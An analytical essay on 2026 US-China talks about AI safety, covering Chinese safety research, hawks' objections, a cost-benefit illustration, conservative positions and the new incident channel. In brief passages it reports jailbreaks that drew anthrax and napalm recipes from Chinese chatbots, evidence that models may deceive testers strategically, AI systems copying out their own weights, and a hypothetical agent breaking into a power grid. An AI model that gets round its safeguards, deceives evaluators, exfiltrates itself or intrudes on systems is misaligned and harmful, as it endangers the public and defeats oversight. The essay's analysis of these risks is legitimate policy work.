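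The rise is large enough to show that Chinese scientists are not ignoring the subject. It is weaker evidence of how much of Chinese AI research goes to safety, because the whole field has grown quickly and the count does not include the total number of AI papers. The count also depends on what Concordia, which exists to promote work on these risks, accepts as a frontier safety paper. Many such papers concern misuse, for example how to stop a model from explaining how to make a poison. Concordia's own tests of advanced models in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

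According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work in China also has almost no funding, partly because the law puts charities under the Party's leadership and donors prefer state-approved causes. Graduates who care about AI safety usually have to find other work. If Chinese safety research depends on the state, it will probably keep growing only as long as officials want it to.

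Chinese AI companies may be feeling more pressure to take safety seriously. In December 2026, Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

### Common baselines without common rules

The most developed proposal built on this evidence is Christina Knight and Scott Singer's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). They compare AI with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but follow the same safety standards. They concede that each country will interpret risk through its own laws and culture, but think the two can agree on a small set of severe dangers that plainly threaten both, and on general methods for finding and reducing them.

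They acknowledge that Beijing has historically put content security first, so regulators and companies concentrated on making models match the Party's priorities. They also acknowledge that China lacks America's technical means of measuring catastrophic risk. American government research they cite found that one DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. Standard tricks for getting round its safeguards worked 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American systems. Anyone can download that model, so its flaws are a problem for America too.

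The admission weakens their case if Chinese testers have spent most of their effort on political content, because the two sides then have less experience to exchange, and Knight and Singer accept that cooperation is worth only as much as the technical capacity each side brings. But it also strengthens their case, because a country with poor safeguards and widely used models is the one whose practices most need improving. They also see Chinese testing widening beyond political content. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in 2025 and found chemical and biological risks in most of them, along with signs that several might deceive people strategically.

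Under their rule, the two sides should discuss how to look for dangers but not share what they find. For example, they could compare ways of running a laboratory study that measures how much an AI system helps people carry out a dangerous experiment. Volunteers would try a harmless stand-in for the experiment, some with the system's help and some without. The rule would also let the two sides discuss filters placed around a model, but not its inner workings.

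The case for talks draws on the example of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, tightened its law and set up a national ethics committee, and many of its rules now match Western ones "at least on paper". Beijing did move towards a foreign standard, but it did so after a scandal on its own territory that embarrassed it in front of the world's scientists, and nobody can say how much the foreign advice added. If AI follows the same course, talks held before an accident may achieve little, though they could leave Beijing with better rules to copy after one.

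### How hawks answer

A hawk can reply that **statements are easy to make without acting on them**, and there is good evidence for this. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), only nine of which had results out by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, and SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American firms. Concordia found that half of the ten leading developers had published some results in the past year, which is compatible with this because one disclosure is enough to count a company. Even the latest version of China's safety framework, whose drafters warn of models that deceive their testers, imposes no duties that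 increase with a model's abilities.

China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes a cruder test, in which researchers used well-known tricks to get accurate instructions for making anthrax and napalm from DeepSeek's R1, and detailed recipes from an Alibaba chatbot. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried just one of the same prompts. A hawk might say that a government seriously afraid of catastrophe would have fixed this before writing rules on heroic martyrs.

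Supporters of talks can point out that Washington's statements don't guarantee action either. The Trump administration repealed Biden's executive order on AI, and no federal law requires American companies to publish their tests. This is a fair reply to the charge of Chinese hypocrisy, but it doesn't make Beijing any more likely to act.

Hawks also say that **scientists don't speak for the Party**. In Wasil and Durgin's sample, the catastrophic warnings came almost entirely from scholars. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society and his colleagues report that contacts close to the regulators told Graylin in Shanghai in July 2026 that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. He concluded that proposals built on loss of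 control were "unlikely to gain traction" and that proposals for stopping criminals and terrorists might do better. This is the most damaging evidence against the shared-fear argument, because Graylin favours engagement and reached his view by asking people in China.

The objection is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Xi's speech and the CICIR essay did not come from independent scientists. In September 2026 Concordia AI also reported that China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control, but a regulator can flag a risk without making companies address it.

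The last answer is that **Beijing fears falling behind more than it fears runaway AI**. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains why this would be rational. Chinese companies have less computing power and slower progress, so they think the point at which AI could improve itself beyond human control is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree, and they care more about supply chains and about getting AI into use across the economy. For them a slowdown would mean giving up the chase to avoid a danger that they consider remote. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily called the idea a "self-serving bid for profit". Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, argued that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", as quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate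 on AI dangers?*

American officials have much the same fear of losing the race. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". At present, then, the fear the two governments share is mostly of losing to each other. Hawks are right that this makes a joint slowdown very unlikely, but it matters much less for measures that wouldn't set either side back in the race, such as comparing test methods or warning each other about accidents.

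### When talks would pay: an illustration

A simple calculation shows what the two camps disagree about. **The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured any of them.** Talks are worth holding if

p × B > L + T

where p is the chance that Beijing acts on a danger because of the talks, B is the benefit to the United States if it does, L is the cost of the legitimacy that talks give Beijing, and T is the cost of any technology that leaks. Let B be 100, L be 4 and T be 3. The costs add up to 7, so talks break even when p is 7 per cent.

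| Chance that Beijing acts (p) | Expected benefit (p × B) | Costs (L + T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | Gain of 3 |
| 7% | 7 | 7 | Break-even |
| 2% | 2 | 7 | Loss of 5 |

Two people can agree about every downside and still disagree about talks because one thinks p is 10 per cent and the other 2 per cent. Graylin's findings, the SemiAnalysis figures and China Daily's mockery lower the estimate, while Xi's speech and the growth in research raise it. The estimate depends at least as much on what Washington asks for, since p is probably close to zero for a halt in development and a good deal higher for an exchange of testing methods.

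The threshold depends on the values of L and T. A critic who thinks that legitimising Party control is a grave harm might set L at 20, which would put the threshold for p at 23 per cent. If negotiators kept all technical methods off the agenda, T could fall to zero and the threshold to 4 per cent. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) gives an example of the trade-off behind T, in which help from abroad makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

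The estimate of the benefit, B, needs the most care. Someone who believes that runaway AI could kill everybody may set B at 1,000 or more, so that p need only exceed 0.7 per cent. But with a figure that large, the same calculation would justify much worse bargains. A concession on chips that added 50 to the costs would be justified if p were above 5.7 per cent. Hawks fear that American negotiators will reason this way.

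It is also easy to overestimate p, which covers only what Beijing does *because of* the talks. This is a problem for the argument from regime security, because if the Party has its own strong reason to keep AI under control, it will do much to control it without American encouragement, and talks will add less. Talks would add most if Chinese leaders had the motive but, as Chan suggests, thought the danger was distant. American evidence of recent accidents might then change their minds, unless they took it for a trap.

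### Why a hotline depends less on p

Most proposals for talks help only if Beijing changes how it supervises Chinese AI, but a hotline for AI incidents, like the channel the two governments announced in September 2026, can be useful even without such changes. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States on their electricity supply and might have little time to decide how to respond. Xiao warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake such a failure for a deliberate act and retaliate. A quick message from Washington could prevent that, even if China had never tested a model for loss of control.

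In the illustration, a hotline's benefit does not depend on p. Suppose that benefit is 5, after allowing for the chance that nobody answers or believes the message. Suppose also that L is still 4 and that T is zero, because a warning need not reveal how a model works. The hotline then has a net benefit of 1 even if p is zero, whereas ordinary talks have a net loss of 5 when p is 2 per cent.

It depends on Chinese officials answering the phone and, for warnings from China, on their telling the truth, which is doubtful. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai used to publish a list of software flaws that its model had found, but it has taken the list down and says that future findings will go through state databases. Chinese companies' technical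 papers mention agents that crashed internal systems, but none that broke out of a properly secured test environment or harmed an outsider, either because this has not happened in China or because nobody has disclosed it.

Washington might therefore send most of the warnings, at least at first, and Chinese state television could report each one as another American failure. A hawk could reasonably ask why the United States should admit its accidents to a government that will not do the same. But the American warnings mainly protect Americans, since they are meant to stop Beijing from responding to an accident as if it were an attack.

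## Conservatives who accept narrow talks

Some conservatives expect Beijing to cheat and still want American officials to talk to it about AI. A hotline appeals to them because it could protect Americans even if Chinese officials are often dishonest. Their position has four conditions:

- The talks cover only a few dangers that threaten both countries.
- Export controls stay off the agenda.
- Washington keeps up its pressure on Chinese AI or increases it.
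- Washington does not endorse the way China governs AI.

The best-known statements of the position come from a Republican senator, a former Pentagon official and a former Biden adviser. None of the three spells out the fourth condition. They write about cheating, theft and the American lead, and seem to assume that a short agenda will leave no room for endorsing censorship.

### Three versions of the position

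Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Bessent and four other senior officials on 13 May 2026, the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing. His letter, which appears in his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), called it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI with China. But he thought hopes of a "grand bargain" were naive, and he opposed agreements modelled on arms control, citing the Party's record of deception and the difficulty of monitoring AI. He proposed that Washington raise an AI policy with Beijing only if the policy would be worth adopting alone for security reasons, even if China might cheat.

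Banks asked whether AI companies should have to tell the government when a system tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company's computers. Such a rule passes the test because it would benefit Washington whether or not Beijing adopted one. A joint halt in training fails for Banks because America would lose its lead if it stopped alone. But it passes for somebody who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, since that person would want America to stop even if China did not. People can therefore use the test to settle the agenda only if they roughly agree about the danger.

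Banks's test also doesn't show that talks are worthwhile. If Washington would adopt a policy anyway, talks add only the chance that Beijing will follow. A critic who thinks meeting Chinese officials does serious harm could therefore accept the test and still refuse to meet them.

Banks took loss of control seriously and wrote of "unresolved questions" about whether people can control powerful AI systems. But he insisted that America must be first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research, the point at which many scientists most fear losing control. He called the two goals a "dual mandate" and did not say which should give way if they conflict.

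Mark Beall, who had argued for talks in Shanghai and Beijing that April, described himself as a sceptic of broad cooperation with China in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He proposed a "competition floor". Above the floor, America would compete without restraint and tighten export controls. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on weaponised and runaway AI. He asked the May summit for only one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and an official on each side with the power to work out the details.

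Beall reported that every Chinese contact he met complained about export controls, limits on remote access to computing power and American blacklists, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. He took this as proof that Trump's pressure was working, but their behavior is equally consistent with the suspicion that Beijing wants safety talks to ease the pressure. When Beall mentioned the nuclear coordination that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Chinese counterpart answered that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union", which supports McGuire's account of Chinese thinking about arms control.

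McGuire shares much of this outlook, although he served under Biden. He saw three options for Washington:

1. It could loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that Beijing behaves well.
2. It could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in the controls, while holding talks only about safety.
3. It could leave things as they are and wait for a disaster to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

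He considered only the second responsible. He estimated that tighter controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its own promises because superior American systems could detect cheating. Until then, he thought, a dialogue could build relationships but not produce an effective agreement.

| | Banks | Beall | McGuire |
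|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects for talks now | Policies worth adopting alone | Weaponised and runaway AI | Safety only |
| Pressure on China | Extend the American lead | Tighten export controls | Close every loophole, and keep the controls out of the talks |
| Source of leverage | The test does not rely on any | America already has enough | A much longer lead |
| Long-term aim | No arms-control treaty | Coordination that survives quarrels over other subjects | An agreement that limits American AI too |

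McGuire differs most from the conservatives in the last row of the table. He sees pressure partly as a way to reach a real agreement later, one that would impose at least modest limits on American systems. Banks does not want such an agreement.

One weakness of McGuire's plan is that an America two years ahead would have less reason to accept limits on itself. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when America had far more nuclear weapons, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A large lead may therefore be compatible with a hotline but an obstacle to more ambitious agreements.

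### Senators on both sides

Senators' reactions to the plan for talks in May didn't follow party lines. Lankford, a Republican, supported it, and Kim, a Democrat, was open to it. Blumenthal, also a Democrat, told Semafor that the two countries were "more competing than cooperating" and that he didn't see a path to useful talks at that point.

Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist who sits with the Democrats as an independent, welcomed the talks two days before Banks did. He compared them to the nuclear negotiations between Reagan and Gorbachev, according to his office, and wanted progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Banks, a China hawk, would presumably have called that naive, and he supported the meeting for an almost opposite purpose.

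Banks and Blumenthal both doubt that Beijing is trustworthy. Blumenthal thinks talks would probably lead to theft, but Banks thinks Washington can choose subjects on which Chinese cheating would do little harm. Narrowing the agenda addresses Blumenthal's concern only if American officials can also keep secrets out of the conversation.

### From Bessent's attack to the September summit

In April, Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to the Capitol. On 14 May, he announced from the Beijing summit that the US and China would set up a protocol on AI safety. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said Washington could hold such talks because it was "in the lead". He said the aim was to agree on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

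The two positions are more compatible than they look. In April Bessent had objected to letting any other country set the global standard. If Washington negotiates while it is ahead and concentrates on terrorists and criminals, it can still hope to write most of the standard itself.

The White House was slower to commit. Its list of results from the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covered Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but not AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China did announce the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, and takes the difference as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready.

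The first exchange was in September, during trade talks in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent concentrated on this system, according to Berkowitz. The Chinese commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, confirmed that a dialogue on AI had taken place but did not describe the discussion.

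Trump gave his negotiators little room to offer more. He said before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and added on social media, "That is China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi instead publicly emphasized that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The two governments then agreed to hold a continuing dialogue about the technology's "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's promise that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately wrote on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Banks had also sent his letter to Kratsios, and the two men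 have similar views on the scope of the talks.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned both sides to "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

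Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Beall's Chinese contacts had complained about such limits, and McGuire had listed remote cloud access among the loopholes Washington should close. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport on 18 November and met him the next day.

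It is unclear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. Beijing's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on the two countries to guard against "safety risks" from AI, but it mentions no separate session of the dialogue and no exchange on testing. VOA did not mention a separate session either. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the presidents' meeting. If so, the round took place, and its one known result on AI was the understanding about military decisions. If the White House meant a working session between officials, neither government appears to have announced one.

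The evidence for the military understanding is what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, according to the Singaporean news site AsiaOne. The understanding requires only that humans take part in decisions that use AI. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that AI must "always" remain under human control, which covers far more than warfare and commits nobody to anything specific. It didn't mention the military in that passage or report that Trump had agreed.

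Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies. He warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever AI recommends. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on the principle but did not define those decisions.

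### Trade talks with two names

Whether the dialogue is part of the trade talks bears directly on the hawks' objection. China's commerce ministry described the September session as part of the trade consultations, Global Times reported. The White House did not describe the new dialogue that way, although Bessent, who leads the trade talks for Trump, also led the work on AI.

This arrangement has some advantages, since the trade negotiators meet often and Trump listens to Bessent. But it is nearly the opposite of what Beall wanted, which was a framework that "holds regardless of how the rest of the relationship moves". The trade truce between the two countries faces a deadline in January 2027. If it collapsed, the AI dialogue might end too.

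The other feature is the name. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Within a day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", and Xi was still using that term in Shenzhen eight weeks later. Beijing may have agreed only that the Americans could use their own word, or Washington may have overstated what Xi accepted. Either way, the differing accounts of this small agreement are a poor sign for agreeing on harder matters, such as the definition of an AI incident.

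The naming dispute has one benefit for those who worry about legitimation. Neither title contains the word "safety", and both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, which does not require them to define safety. Bessent had spoken in May of a safety protocol, but by September the two governments were no longer advertising an agreement on safety as such.

### How the hawks' worries fare

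A dialogue of this kind gives the Party less standing than critics feared a summit declaration would, because the two sides have not signed a text that Beijing could read as endorsing its own idea of safety. The risk is in how Chinese officials describe what was agreed. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The White House announced only an exchange of views and an incident channel. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, counts using AI to invent political rumours as misuse. Wang did not say that he meant this, but his version makes it easier for Beijing to claim later that the agreement covers it.

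Americans can also blur the line without meaning to. Lankford, explaining his support for talks, told Semafor that the Chinese would face "threats on their culture" just as Americans would. He may have been thinking of children or jobs, but a Chinese censor could use the same phrase to defend deleting a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen.

The evidence on technology favours the conservatives who accept talks. Washington tightened its controls three days before Shenzhen, and Beijing went ahead with the meeting anyway. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Beijing did not make relief on chips a condition of discussing AI. This is one case, and Xi had other reasons to welcome Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new export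 controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing it. If she is right, Beijing is seeking relief through Trump himself, and a rule that keeps chips out of the AI dialogue would not prevent that.

The agenda also carries smaller risks. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is close to work that researchers consider risky between rivals, although describing a method gives away less than testing models together. Warning the other side about an incident could also give away useful information. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network through an unknown software flaw, fully explaining the incident would reveal the flaw to Beijing. Paul Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

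The Asia Society analysts thought that biological, nuclear and radiological weapons might be an easier subject to start with than hacking, which is contentious because of Chinese attacks on American infrastructure and theft of American technology. Experts expect the channel to cover mostly cyber incidents, so the governments have begun with one of the most sensitive subjects.

The design avoids the problem of **compliance** because it requires almost nothing. Beijing can hardly break a promise to exchange views, and the incident channel has no agreed threshold for when an official should send a warning, so a failure to send one would be hard to establish. That suits Banks, whose test assumes cheating. The military understanding fits his test less well, because Washington would have to want humans involved in its own military decisions even if China's armed forces left them out. An American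 commander who feared losing to a faster enemy might not want that, and the fear would be strongest in a war, when the understanding would matter most.

At a Council on Foreign Relations panel after the September summit, McGuire said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He still thought the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each side sees the dangers. The talks have made a small start toward that goal.

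People who want much stronger action find narrow talks inadequate. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good". Conservatives who accept narrow talks therefore face criticism from opponents who distrust Beijing and from people who think the danger requires more than a modest dialogue.

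### Who would do the work

Even willing governments would struggle to make the dialogue useful, according to the Asia Society. Its analysts describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people who can give orders.

In the United States, most of the testing expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Five leading companies voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it cannot stop a release. Politics has weakened it further. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has little experience with AI, and the analysts expected its small staff to be stretched.

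China's problem is similar. The commerce and foreign ministries can attend talks, but neither can direct the security services, the economic planners or the armed forces. The China AI Safety and Development Association connects laboratories that test models but tests none itself. This is a particular problem for the Shenzhen understanding. Xi commands the armed forces and could order them to keep humans involved, but officials who negotiate tariffs could not find out whether the forces had obeyed.

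The analysts said they would watch for Zeng Yi in the Chinese delegation as a sign of how Beijing was approaching the talks. Zeng was one of the two scholars whose invitation to the Capitol Bessent had criticised. If Beijing sent him, Bessent's own dialogue would depend on the sort of adviser he had objected to hearing in April.

Beall and the Asia Society also explain the failure of the Geneva talks differently. Beall thinks the talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage. The Asia Society mainly blames the choice of generalist diplomats and White House staff, who had neither the technical knowledge nor the authority over advanced models to keep the talks going when administrations changed. If the Asia Society is right, tighter export controls will not fix the problem, because pressure on Beijing does not provide the Treasury with staff who can evaluate a model. Its analysts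 warned that an endorsement by the two presidents, without agencies able to follow it up, would produce "a channel, not a process".

Triolo told VOA that for an incident channel, both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already has such a rule for serious cyber incidents. In Washington, Banks was still asking in May when companies should have to report, and the executive order that Trump signed in June only encouraged them to let the government examine certain models before release. Without a reporting rule, American officials can warn Beijing only about accidents that companies choose to disclose or that officials discover themselves.
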